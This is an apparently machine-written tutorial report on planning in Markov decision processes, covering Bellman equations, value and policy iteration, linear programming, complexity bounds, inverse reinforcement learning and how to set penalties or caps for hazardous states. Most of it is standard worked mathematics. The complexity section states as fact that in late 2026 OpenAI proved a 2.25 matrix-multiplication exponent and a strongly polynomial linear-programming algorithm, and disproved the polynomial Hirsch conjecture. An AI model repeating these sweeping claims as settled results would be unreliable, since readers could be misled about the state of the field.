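# Planning in Markov decision processes when the reward function is known and when it must be inferred

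## The planning problem and where the reward comes from

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Operations researchers developed it in the 1950s, and it is now also used in economics, ecology, robotics and machine learning. It is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied sequences of random events in which what happens next depends only on the present. Planning in an MDP means working out how to act so that the total reward over time is as large as possible on average. Most of the theory assumes that someone has already assigned a numerical reward to each thing that can happen. In many practical problems nobody has done this, or nobody can, and the best evidence about the rewards is the behaviour of a person who seems to know what is worth doing.

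### The parts of the model

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, illustrates the planning problem with a small example. An agent, meaning whatever makes the decisions, starts in the bottom left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall filling one square. The square it occupies is the *state*. In every state it can choose among four *actions*, which are trying to move up, down, left or right. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each.

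These *transition probabilities* have the Markov property, meaning that they depend only on the current square and the chosen move, not on how the agent got there. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) describes the state as a sufficient summary of everything in the past that matters for later decisions. The modeller therefore has to include in the state any part of the past that matters, such as how much fuel the agent has burnt.

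Two squares end the run, one with a reward of +1 and the other with −1. Every other square gives a reward of −0.04 per visit. This assignment of numbers is the *reward function*, and the agent aims to maximise its total reward. Some writers define the reward on the state alone, others on the state and action or on the whole transition, but the choice makes no fundamental difference. Control engineers often minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which only flips the sign.

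The agent needs a *policy*, a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of taking each action, in every state it might reach. A fixed list of moves is not enough. The direct way to the good exit is to go up twice and then right three times, but all five moves succeed only about one time in three (0.8⁵), and after a slip the rest of the list may be useless.

The *value* of a policy from a given state is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. States with the same reward can have different values. The square beside the good exit and the square beneath the bad one both have a reward of −0.04, but under the best policy their values are 0.918 and 0.388, respectively.

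Many problems have no natural end, and then a plain sum of rewards can grow without limit. The usual remedy is a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. A reward that lies t steps ahead counts for γᵗ times its face value, so the value becomes

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E stands for the average over everything chance might do. With γ = 0.9 and no reward above 1, the total can never pass 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Discounting at γ amounts to charging interest at a rate of 1/γ − 1, about 11 per cent here. Setting γ = 1 gives back the plain sum, which is safe as long as the agent is certain to reach an end state sooner or later. That condition can fail. If the ordinary squares in the grid paid a positive reward, the best policy would keep away from both exits for ever and pile up an infinite total.

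A small change in the reward function can change the best policy, even when the grid and the chance of slipping stay the same. From the third square of the bottom row, the agent can take a shortcut past the bad exit or go the long way round. The long way is best when the penalty for each step is 0.04. When the penalty is between 0.085 and 0.4278, the shortcut is best despite the risk of slipping into the bad exit.

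### Two routes

The two-route example reduces the grid to that choice. A traveller wants to get from a starting point to a destination. Each step subtracts 1 from the total reward, and arriving adds 10. The long route takes six steps and is safe. The short route takes two, but with probability p it ends in a *hazardous state*, which is a state that causes harm when the traveller enters it, whether or not the reward function includes that harm. Here the harm subtracts C from the total reward. It also ends the trip, so the traveller doesn't receive the 10. Discounting is unnecessary because both routes end. The only decision is which route to take at the start, so a policy is a choice of route.

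The long route is worth 10 − 6 = 4. On the short route the two steps cost 2, the 10 comes with probability 1 − p, and the loss of C comes with probability p:

−2 + 10(1 − p) − pC = 8 − 10p − pC.

The same sum looks different when it starts from how often each thing happens.

| Event | Reward each time | Expected times per trip, short route | Expected times per trip, long route |
|---|---|---|---|
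| A step | −1 | 2 | 6 |
| Arrival | +10 | 1 − p | 1 |
| The hazard | −C | p | 0 |

Multiply each count by its reward, add up the results for a route, and its value comes out. Counts of this kind, kept separately for every state and action, make up the *occupancy measure* of a policy. For problems that run on without end there is a discounted version, which *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines as

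d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(state s and action a at time t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1, so the value is the sum of occupancy times reward, divided by 1 − γ. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) distinguish this discounted version from the undiscounted counts in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how researchers model travellers' decisions. The undiscounted counts, multiplied by the number of travellers, give a traffic flow: if a thousand people take the short route and p is 0.1, about a hundred of them will end in the hazard. The discounted version is a probability distribution and does not give a head count directly.

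The table also separates two things that the formula combines. The counts depend on the route and on p, and for a given route they don't change with C. The reward column depends on how bad the harm is, not on the traveller's movements. Someone who watches the traveller gets evidence about the counts but doesn't see the reward column.

### Who knows the reward

In the simplest case, the planner knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function, and has to find the policy with the highest value. It can calculate this policy before the agent takes any action. The classic method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the end of the problem. Gammelli and colleagues list its need for perfect knowledge as one of its main limitations, since friction and contact between surfaces, for example, are hard for a robot's designers to model accurately. In the two-route example,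 the planner would know both p and C, and would only have to compare 8 − 10p − pC with 4.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent starts with less information. It knows its current state and the available actions, and after each action it observes the new state and receives a numerical reward. It does not know the reward function, and usually it does not know the transition probabilities either. It has to find a good policy by trial and error, dividing its time between trying unfamiliar actions and repeating those that have brought high rewards. When a reward comes late, as at the end of a chess game, it also has to work out which earlier moves led to it. Learning by trial and error is a drawback when there are hazards, because the traveller finds out what C is by falling in. At p = 0.1, this takes an average of ten trips on the short route.

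The line between these two cases is partly a matter of convention. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that artificial agents do not perceive reward in the world. A programmer has to write the reward function, and by convention the learner is not shown the code. In one example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. A learner that sees only the reward values gets nothing until it happens to complete the whole errand, whereas one with access to the code has the order of the steps from the start, coffee first and office second. In their experiments, learners that could exploit this structure needed less experience and ended up with better policies. When the reward function is already written in code, it therefore makes sense to give the agent access to it, since discovering it by trial and error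 may take a long time.

Sometimes no one has written down the reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as a task where it may be hard to write down exactly how to trade one desirable thing off against another. A good driver balances speed against caution without being able to state how much weight each gets. In this setting, the planner is given the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, and a record of the states a *demonstrator* visited and the actions they took there. It is given no rewards, not even samples of them. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) writes this starting point as M \ R, an MDP minus its reward function. The planner has to find a reward function that accounts for the behaviour and then, in most applications, a policy that performs well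 under that reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the inference problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The problem is still called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), though later work often drops the assumption that the behaviour is optimal.

Roboticists often have a robot copy the demonstrator's actions, a method called behaviour cloning that needs no reward function. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has only an expert's routes to learn from. If the robot has learnt only to turn right at a particular junction, it won't know what to do at a junction the expert never visited, but it can choose sensibly there if it has learnt that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs. Ng and Russell also had a scientific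 motive for inferring rewards. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they had in mind models of human and animal learning, and thought that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does. These advantages depend on recovering something close to the right reward, which behaviour alone does not guarantee, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour.

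*Showing versus Doing*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, reports an experiment that includes all three situations. Sixty people, two of whom the researchers later excluded for missing data, had to cross a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the player 2 points, and players couldn't tell which by looking. In the learning rounds, they found out by trial and error, stepping on tiles and watching their score. Later the experimenters told them which colours were safe, which gave them the reward function directly. The researchers then fed the players' paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which estimated the value of each colour from the paths alone.

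Some players were playing only for points, and they took efficient routes. Others knew that another person would watch them and then apply what they learnt to a different grid. These players crossed several safe colours and doubled back, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for the rest. The algorithm's estimates were closer to the true rewards when it learnt from the players who were trying to teach. This makes sense, because a player who walks straight to the goal touches few tiles and reveals little about the others. Outside a laboratory, most demonstrators are like the players who played for points, in that they are doing a task without trying to teach it.

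The rest of this report mostly sets aside trial-and-error learning, which has a vast literature of its own, and compares a planner who has the reward function with one who has only watched somebody act on it. The two-route example shows the difference. Take p = 0.1, so that the short route is worth 7 − 0.1C and the long one is worth 4. If C is 10, the short route is worth 6 and the traveller should take it. If C is 50, the short route is worth 2 and the traveller should take the long one. Even with a perfect map and the exact chance of an accident, a planner cannot tell which route is better without information about C. Now suppose the planner sees a demonstrator, who knows C and always picks the better route, take the long one. That rules out a C of 10 but does not distinguish 50 from 500, because the demonstrator would take the long route in either case, however many times the trip was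 repeated. If the demonstrator had taken the short route, the planner could have ruled out 50, but not 10, 5 or 0.

Even this much assumes that the demonstrator faced the same p, counted a step as 1 and arrival as 10, knew about the short route and was free to use it. Tran and colleagues give an example from traffic research. A traveller who bypasses a tolled road may be sensitive to the price, but may instead have a school deadline to meet, no vehicle available, incomplete information or congestion to avoid. The GPS record may also have a gap. A flexible enough reward function can fit the behaviour under any of these six explanations, so missing GPS data can be mistaken for an aversion to tolls.

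## Computing the best policy when the reward is given

A planner who has the reward function could work out the value of every policy and keep the best. In the four-by-three grid, the agent can choose among four moves on each of nine squares, which makes 4⁹ = 262,144 policies. A computer can evaluate that many, but a grid with a hundred open squares has about 10⁶⁰. Because of the Markov property, the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so a planner using the standard methods can solve for one number per state instead of comparing whole policies.

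### The Bellman equation

If the planner already had the value of every square, choosing a move would be easy. For each move it would average the values of the squares the agent might land on, and then it would take the move with the highest average. But the values themselves depend on the moves the agent will make later, which looks circular. The mathematician Richard Bellman wrote the circle down as an equation in 1957:

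V(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) is the most that any policy can earn, on average, from state s onwards. R(s) is the reward the agent collects in s. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, so the sum is the average value of the next state. The max is the highest such average over all actions, and γ discounts it because it lies one step ahead. An exit has no next state, so its value is just its reward.

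When the reward depends on the action as well as the state, the reward term goes inside the max. In the two-route example, if we treat each route as a single action, the equation for the starting point is V = max(4, 8 − 10p − pC), which is the traveller's original comparison between the two routes.

Each state has one equation and one unknown, its value. *Making Complex Decisions* shows that when γ is below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies all the equations. A policy that takes a maximising action in every state is then optimal, whatever square the agent starts from. If there is a deadline, the best action also depends on the time remaining, so the modeller has to include that time in the state. For example, an agent on the third square of the bottom row with three moves left has to head straight for the +1 exit, while an agent with a hundred moves left has time to take the long way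 round.

### Value iteration on the grid

The max makes the equations nonlinear, so linear algebra can't solve them directly. *Value iteration* starts with a guess of every state's value, puts the guesses into the right-hand side of each equation, and takes the results as the next guesses. One pass over all the states is called a sweep.

In the grid with no discounting (γ = 1), the exits have fixed values of +1 and −1, and every other square starts with a guess of 0. On the square beside the good exit, the best move is right, which reaches the exit with probability 0.8. With probability 0.1 the agent slips upwards, hits the edge and stays put, and with probability 0.1 it slips to the square below. The first sweep gives this square a value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.04 = 0.76. Every other square gets −0.04, because none of them borders the good exit and the agent can avoid the bad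 one. The second sweep uses these values to raise the value beside the exit to 0.832, and the third raises it to 0.890.

The influence of the good exit spreads by one square per sweep. The start is five moves away, so for four sweeps its value only falls, by 0.04 each time, to −0.16. On the fifth sweep it jumps to about 0.16. After enough sweeps the numbers stop moving, and the values, laid out like the grid, are these:

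| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.918 | +1 (exit) |
| Middle row | 0.762 | wall | 0.660 | −1 (exit) |
| Bottom row | 0.705 (start) | 0.655 | 0.611 | 0.388 |

Updating the start square once more shows that the values are consistent. The square above it is worth 0.762 and the square to its right is worth 0.655. Bumping into the edge leaves the agent in the start square, which is worth 0.705.

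| Move from the start | Average value of the next square |
|---|---|
| Up | 0.8 × 0.762 + 0.1 × 0.705 + 0.1 × 0.655 = 0.746 |
| Left | 0.9 × 0.705 + 0.1 × 0.762 = 0.711 |
| Down | 0.9 × 0.705 + 0.1 × 0.655 = 0.700 |
| Right | 0.8 × 0.655 + 0.1 × 0.762 + 0.1 × 0.705 = 0.671 |

Up is the best action. Subtracting the step penalty of 0.04 from 0.746 gives 0.706, which differs from the 0.705 in the grid only because the inputs are rounded.

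For the third square of the bottom row, the same sum gives 0.611 for going left, the long way round that leads away from the −1 exit, and 0.592 for going up, the shortcut. Going up is worth less because a slip to the right puts the agent on the 0.388 square, and the square above is next to the −1 exit. The margin is only about 0.02, so a higher step penalty makes the shortcut the better choice.

### How far the values are from the truth

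Suppose two planners begin with different guesses that are never more than 1 apart on any square. Both apply one update. For any given move, their averages over the next squares can't be more than 1 apart, because an average of differences never exceeds the largest of them. The same goes for the best averages. The reward is identical for both, and γ multiplies everything else, so after the update the two sets of values are at most γ apart. Writing B for the update and ‖·‖ for the largest difference over all states,

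‖BV − BV′‖ ≤ γ ‖V − V′‖.

The update leaves the true values unchanged, so if one of the two guesses is the true values, each sweep multiplies the error in the other guess by at most γ.

This gives the planner a count of sweeps in advance. If no reward is larger than Rmax in size, no value can be larger than Rmax/(1 − γ), and an error of at most ε takes no more than

N = log(2Rmax / (ε(1 − γ))) / log(1/γ)

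sweeps. With Rmax = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 73. Asking for a hundred times more accuracy adds only 44 or so. Raising γ to 0.99 is much more expensive, since it takes the count to 986. A planner can save time by choosing a small γ, but then it largely ignores consequences that come late, and some of those may matter a great deal.

The argument does not prove convergence when γ = 1, because the error bound no longer shrinks. Value iteration still converges on the grid, but the proof then requires technical conditions beyond the existence of exits.

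In practice the planner can stop earlier than the formula suggests by tracking how much the values change. If the last sweep changed no value by more than δ, the next can change none by more than γδ, the one after that by no more than γ²δ, and so on. All the remaining changes add up to at most γδ/(1 − γ). So once the largest change in a sweep is below ε(1 − γ)/γ, every value is within ε of its true value. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.0011. Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026), in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, rely on a related bound that applies to any set of guesses, however they were produced. No guess is further from its true value than the largest change made by one update, divided by 1 − γ.

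The error in the values limits how much reward the agent can lose by acting on them. If the values are off by at most ε, one action can look better than it is by γε and another can look worse by the same amount, so a wrong choice loses at most 2γε. If the agent makes such a mistake at every step forever, the discounted losses add up to at most 2γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the total loss is at most 18 times the error in the values.

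That bound is often much larger than the actual loss. When *Making Complex Decisions* runs value iteration on the grid with γ = 0.9, the policy is already optimal after four sweeps, although the largest error in the value estimates is still 0.46. At that point the bound allows a loss of 8.28, on a grid where no policy can lose more than 2. The ranking of the actions usually stops changing well before the value estimates converge.

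### Policy iteration

*Policy iteration*, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, takes advantage of this by working on the policy directly. The planner starts with any policy and computes its exact value in every state. Then it checks in each state whether taking a different action once, and following the old policy afterward, would do better, and switches to that action if so. It repeats these two steps until the policy stops changing.

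The first step is easier than solving the Bellman equation because the policy already fixes the action in each state, so the max disappears and the equations are linear. If P is now the table of transition probabilities under the policy and r the list of its rewards, the values are V = (I − γP)⁻¹r. The grid gives nine equations in nine unknowns.

In the two-route example with p = 0.1 and C = 50, a planner that starts with the short route calculates that route's value as 2. Looking one step ahead, it finds that the long route is worth 4 and switches. The second round finds no improvement, so the process ends. It always ends in a finite problem, because there are finitely many policies and each round produces a strictly better one until none exists. When no action in any state is better than the one the current policy chooses, the values satisfy the Bellman equation and the policy is optimal.

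For small problems, policy iteration with an exact solution at each round is often the quickest method. On large problems each round is slow, because solving n linear equations by standard elimination takes on the order of n³ operations, which is 10¹⁸ for a million states. Value iteration needs many more rounds, but each takes little computation when an action leads to only a few possible states. *Modified policy iteration* is a compromise that is often faster than both. It replaces the exact solution with a few value-iteration sweeps in which the policy stays fixed, and then improves the policy as before.

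Under mild conditions, the planner can also update any subset of states in any order and still converge, so it can concentrate on the states that a sensible policy will visit. It doesn't need accurate values for states that such a policy avoids, such as the bottom of a cliff.

### The linear programme

A third method solves for the occupancy measure d(s, a) instead of the values or the policy. Since value is proportional to the sum of occupancy times reward, the planner can look for the occupancy that makes Σ d(s, a) R(s, a) as large as possible, provided that some policy really produces it. Two conditions guarantee this. No entry may be negative, and for every state s′

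Σₐ d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a),

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The equation says that the agent is in s′ exactly as often as it starts there or arrives from somewhere else, much as the traffic through a junction has to balance.

The quantity to maximise and the conditions are all linear in d, so this is a *linear programme*, which standard software can solve. To turn the solution into a policy, the planner divides d(s, a) by the sum of d over all actions in state s, which gives the probability of taking action a in that state.

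In the two-route example, if x is the share of trips that use the short route, the value is x(8 − 10p − pC) + 4(1 − x). This is a straight line in x, so it is highest at x = 0 or x = 1, or the same everywhere if the two routes tie. Similarly, in the general case, the possible occupancy measures form a many-sided solid, and the best value always occurs at one of its corners. Each corner corresponds to a policy that picks a single action in every state.

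Every linear programme has a dual, and here the dual's unknowns are the values. The dual problem is to find the smallest numbers V(s) such that V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state and action. Its solution is the set of values that satisfies the Bellman equation. Any numbers that satisfy all the inequalities, however they were found, are an upper limit on what any policy can earn, so they can be used to check someone else's work. For example, if a policy earns 3.9 from the start state and V is 4 there, no other policy can improve on it by more than 0.1 from that state.

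For a plain planning problem, value or policy iteration is usually simpler to program. The linear programme is better when the planner wants to constrain the occupancy, for example by capping how often the agent may enter a hazardous state, because there is no obvious way to include such a constraint in the Bellman equation.

It also explains policy iteration geometrically. The simplex method, the classic way to solve a linear programme, moves along the edges of the solid from corner to better corner. In an MDP, moving along an edge means changing the action in one state, so the simplex method is a form of policy iteration that makes one switch at a time. Under the most common version, Dantzig's rule, it makes the switch with the largest immediate improvement. Howard's version changes the action in every state where a switch would bring an improvement, all at once.

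### How much computation an exact answer takes

Value iteration can approximate the true values to any accuracy, but the values of two actions can differ by an arbitrarily small amount, so no accuracy fixed in advance guarantees that the policy that looks best is optimal. Theorists have therefore studied how much computation an exact answer requires. They aim for a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, which means the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in how many numbers the input contains, regardless of how many digits those numbers have.

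Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, distinguish two versions of this standard. The looser version limits only the number of operations, while the stricter one also limits how long the numbers can grow along the way. The difference matters because repeated squaring can reach 2 to the power 2ⁿ in n multiplications, and writing that number down takes about 2ⁿ binary digits.

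Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration is strongly polynomial when the discount factor γ is fixed. Within a limited number of rounds, the algorithm permanently eliminates at least one more inferior action, so the number of actions limits the total number of rounds. For Howard's version, the best bound that Graur and colleagues cite is proportional to A/(1 − γ) × log(1/(1 − γ)) rounds, where A is the total number of state and action pairs. The factor that multiplies A rises from about 23 for γ = 0.9 to about 6,900 for γ = 0.999, so the requirement that γ be fixed is important.

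Graur and colleagues' own method deliberately deletes inferior actions. In each round, it picks a policy, computes its exact values, and uses an approximate solver to estimate the optimal values to within an error ε that is small compared with the policy's shortfall. It then computes each action's *advantage*, which is how much the agent gains or loses by taking that action once instead of collecting the value of the state. At the optimal values, no advantage is positive, and no optimal policy uses an action with a negative advantage. An error of ε in the values can shift an advantage by at most (1 + γ)ε, so an action whose estimated advantage is below −(1 + γ)ε must be inferior, and the algorithm can delete it. If a round deletes no actions, the policy it started with is optimal.

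In each round, the algorithm is only sure to delete actions at least as bad as the worst one in the chosen policy. If the policy contains the worst action of all, the round may delete only that action. A randomly chosen policy usually misses the few worst actions, so the algorithm deletes them all in one round. With 1,000 states and 100 actions in each, choosing policies at random cuts the number of rounds from the order of 100,000 to the order of 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

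The fastest of the resulting algorithms takes about (S²A + S^3.5) log(1/(1 − γ)) operations, again leaving out some logarithms, where S is the number of states and A is the total number of actions across all states. Ye's 2005 interior-point method takes about A⁴ log(S/(1 − γ)). For 1,000 states with 10 actions each, that is roughly 4 × 10¹⁰ operations for the faster algorithm and 10¹⁶ for Ye's, ignoring constants and logarithms.

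Some of these methods spend much of their time evaluating policies exactly, which takes as long as multiplying two S-by-S matrices. Graur and colleagues put that at about S^2.371 operations. That figure is out of date, because OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 that an exponent of 2.25 is achievable (Fortnow, 2026, *Open No More*). For 1,000 states, the lower exponent in theory cuts the number of operations by a little over a factor of two.

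Ian Post and Ye showed that for deterministic processes, where each action has only one possible outcome, the simplex method with Dantzig's rule is strongly polynomial however close the discount factor is to 1. Many researchers hoped for the same result for Howard's policy iteration, which makes every available improvement at once. In *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) proved that it does not hold by constructing deterministic processes, with at most two actions in any state, on which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states.

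Their construction makes policy iteration count in binary. Groups of states represent the digits, and the rewards make it worthwhile to set a digit to 1 only when all the lower digits are already 1, at which point the lower digits return to 0. Each increment improves the policy slightly, so the algorithm goes through every number before reaching the optimum. By their size formula, a 64-digit counter needs 7,561 states, and policy iteration passes through more than 10¹⁹ policies before it stops. Dantzig's rule avoids this because it re-evaluates the policy after every switch, whereas Howard's rule switches states simultaneously, using values that the other states' switches are about to make obsolete.

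This doesn't contradict Ye's 2011 theorem, because the discount factor in the 64-digit example begins with more than 4,500 nines after the decimal point, and his bound is enormous at such a discount. No one uses a discount like that in practice. But Zhong and Ye also proved an exponential lower bound for undiscounted problems where the aim is to maximize the average reward per step, so an extreme discount is not the only source of the difficulty. For these problems, Howard's method is strongly polynomial again if the rewards are small whole numbers.

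Whether stochastic MDPs could be solved in strongly polynomial time for any discount factor γ remained an open question until late 2026. A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming would settle it, because a discounted MDP is a linear programme with γ as part of its data. On 20 October 2026, Dadush and colleagues still described the existence of such an algorithm as an outstanding open question. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that OpenAI published one on 24 November. The number of operations needed to find an exact optimum is therefore bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however close γ is to 1.

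On the same day OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-sided solid. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this rules out a polynomial simplex method for linear programmes in general, as long as the method only moves from corner to corner. This obstacle doesn't apply to MDPs, because two policies for n states differ in at most n actions, so at most n single switches lead from one to the other. The difficulty is finding such a short path without knowing the best policy in advance.

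None of these results addresses the number of states, which is usually what makes planning infeasible in practice. Thirty yes-or-no facts about the world give about a billion states, and an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states may still be too slow to use, in which case planners use approximations.

### Planning again when the map changes

All the checks above use only the model, so a planner can confirm that its policy is within 0.01 of the best possible without observing anyone's behavior. This guarantee holds only for the reward function the planner was given.

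A planner that knows the reward function can also make a new plan when the environment changes. Suppose someone puts down a floor on which the agent never slips. The rewards stay the same, so the planner updates the transition probabilities and runs value iteration again. From the third square of the bottom row, the shortcut now takes three moves and is worth 1 − 3 × 0.04 = 0.88, while the long way takes seven and is worth 0.72. The old policy sent the agent the long way, and a planner that could only copy that policy would still do so on the new floor.

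The traveller's case is similar. With C = 50 and p = 0.1, the long route is better. If the road authority repairs the short route and p falls to 0.02, the short route is worth 8 − 0.2 − 1 = 6.8 and the traveller should switch. The short route is better whenever p is below 4/(10 + C), which is 1/15 for C = 50. A planner who knows C can compute this threshold before anyone uses the repaired road.

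## Setting the penalty for a hazardous state

A planner finds the best policy for whatever reward function it receives, so a designer who wants the agent to avoid a hazardous state usually has to put that into the reward function. Designers commonly do this with a *penalty*, a negative reward for entering the state. The planner weighs the penalty against the agent's other gains and losses, and the designer has to decide how large to make it.

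### The break-even penalty

In the two-route example the penalty is C, and the short route, worth 8 − 10p − pC, ties with the long one, worth 4, when

C* = 4/p − 10.

The long route is better only if the penalty is larger than this. The 4 in the formula is the reward lost to the four extra steps on the long route. The 10 is the arrival reward, which a traveller who ends in the hazard loses anyway, so a smaller penalty is enough to make the long route better.

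The break-even penalty C* is 10 when p = 0.2, 30 when p = 0.1 and 190 when p = 0.02. The less likely an accident is, the larger the penalty has to be to keep the traveller off the short route. When p is above 0.4, C* is negative, and the traveller takes the long route even with no penalty.

The break-even penalty also depends on the step cost, and becomes 4c/p − 10 if a step costs c instead of 1. Suppose p = 0.1 and the penalty is 40, which keeps the traveller on the long route. If the designer later raises the step cost to 1.5 to make the traveller hurry, the break-even penalty rises to 50. The traveller then switches to the short route and ends in the hazard on one trip in ten, even though the penalty is still 40. Multiplying every reward by 100, by contrast, does not change which route is better. Whether 40 is a large penalty therefore depends on the step cost, the arrival reward and the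 chance of an accident.

Behaviour also changes abruptly as the penalty increases. At p = 0.1, the accident rate is 10 per cent for every penalty below 30 and zero for every penalty above 30, so raising the penalty from 5 to 25 has no effect.

The same thing happens in any finite MDP. The value of a fixed policy is a straight line in C, with a downward slope proportional to how often the policy enters the hazard. The planner picks the policy with the highest line. As C grows, it switches to policies that enter the hazard less often, but only where two lines cross. Between crossings, a larger penalty lowers the calculated value without changing any action.

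### Thresholds in the grid

In the four-by-three grid, the bad exit is the hazard. *Making Complex Decisions* keeps the two exits at +1 and −1 and varies the reward for each ordinary step. The bad exit gives 2 less reward than the good one, and the last column of the table converts this difference into an equivalent number of steps.

| Reward per step | What the agent does | Steps that cost as much as the wrong exit |
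|---|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit | Fewer than 1.3 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortest way to the +1 exit and accepts the risk of slipping into the other | 4.7 to 23.5 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Takes no risks, and bumps into walls to avoid slipping | More than 90 |
| Above 0 | Stays away from both exits for ever | Not applicable |

These ranges leave gaps, and *Making Complex Decisions* mentions six further policies that are optimal at other step rewards. The usual step reward of −0.04 falls in one of the gaps, where the agent goes the long way round but doesn't bump into walls.

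Wall-bumping follows from the same break-even calculation as the choice between the two routes, though it looks like a fault. On the square beneath the −1 exit, an agent that tries to go left slips up into the exit one time in ten and stays put one time in ten, so its chance of ending in the exit before it gets away is 1/9. If it pushes down against the edge of the grid, it can't slip upwards. It then gets away only by slipping left, which takes ten moves on average, compared with 1.1 when it tries to go left.

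The safe method therefore costs 8.9 extra moves. In return, the agent avoids a 1/9 chance of getting −1 instead of the value of the next square. From that square, an agent that takes no risks needs 10.3 moves on average to reach the good exit, so with a step penalty of c the square is worth 1 − 10.3c. The two methods break even when

8.9c = (2 − 10.3c)/9,

which gives c = 0.0221, the published threshold. At a step penalty of 0.04 the agent no longer finds the extra moves worthwhile, and one run in 73 from the start square ends in the −1 exit.

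The top row of the table shows a different kind of failure. The agent walks into the −1 exit because the step cost is too high relative to both exits, though a designer might conclude that −1 is too mild. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) proves a condition that prevents agents from giving up in this way, for a reward function with a goal reward α and a negative weight μ on each unit of running cost. If some policy reaches the goal without incurring any constraint penalty, and its running cost is at most τ units, then its total reward is positive whenever μ is above −α/τ. In the paper's set-up, policies that miss the goal or incur a penalty cannot get above zero, so the best policy must reach the goal without a penalty. For the long route, α is 10 and τ is 6, so the step cost has to stay below 1.67. Above that, a traveller who could stay at home would do better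 not to set out.

Adding the same amount to every completed run changes none of these thresholds. In *MDP*, Hahsler programs the grid with rewards on moves instead of squares and gets a value of 0.745 for the start square, compared with 0.705 in the textbook. The value is higher because the last move, into an exit, no longer incurs the 0.04 penalty. Every completed run gains the same 0.04, so the ranking of the policies does not change.

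### A cap on accidents

Sometimes a designer can say how many accidents are tolerable but not how bad each one is. The designer can then use a *constraint*, which limits how often the agent may enter a hazardous state, or the probability that it does, whatever it would gain by doing so. In the linear programme, the constraint is an additional inequality that caps the total occupancy of the hazardous states. An MDP with such constraints is called a *constrained MDP*.

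Suppose the short route ends in the hazard with probability p = 0.1, and a policy's overall chance of ending there is capped at 5 per cent. A policy that takes the short route on a share x of trips ends in the hazard with probability 0.1x, so x can be at most 0.5. Before any penalty, the short route is worth 7 and the long one 4, so the policy earns 4 + 3x on average. The best policy within the cap therefore takes each route half the time and earns an average of 5.5.

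No fixed penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. The value is linear in x, so a penalty below 30 makes the short route best on every trip, and a penalty above 30 makes the long route best. At exactly 30, every mixture of the two routes earns 4, including mixtures that exceed the cap.

The number 30 is nevertheless informative. It is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the constraint, the price per accident at which the planner no longer gains by exceeding the cap. To find it, the planner charges λ for each unit of accident probability above 0.05 and refunds λ for each unit below, and then maximises

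4 + 3x − λ(0.1x − 0.05).

For any λ of zero or more, the maximum is at least as high as the best value under the cap, because the charge never lowers the value of a policy that keeps to the cap. The maximum is 7 − 0.05λ when λ is below 30 and 4 + 0.05λ when it is above 30. The lowest of these upper limits is 5.5, at λ = 30, which equals the constrained policy's value. The multiplier also gives the rate at which a stricter cap lowers the best value. Tightening the cap from 5 to 4 per cent lowers that value by 0.01 × 30 = 0.3.

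The multiplier is not enough to determine the cap. In this example, any cap strictly between 0 and 10 per cent has a multiplier of 30, although a cap of 1 per cent allows the short route on one trip in ten and a cap of 9 per cent allows it on nine in ten. Above 10 per cent the cap no longer binds, and the multiplier is zero. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) proves more generally that a constraint changes the reward the best policy effectively maximises only if that policy meets the constraint exactly.

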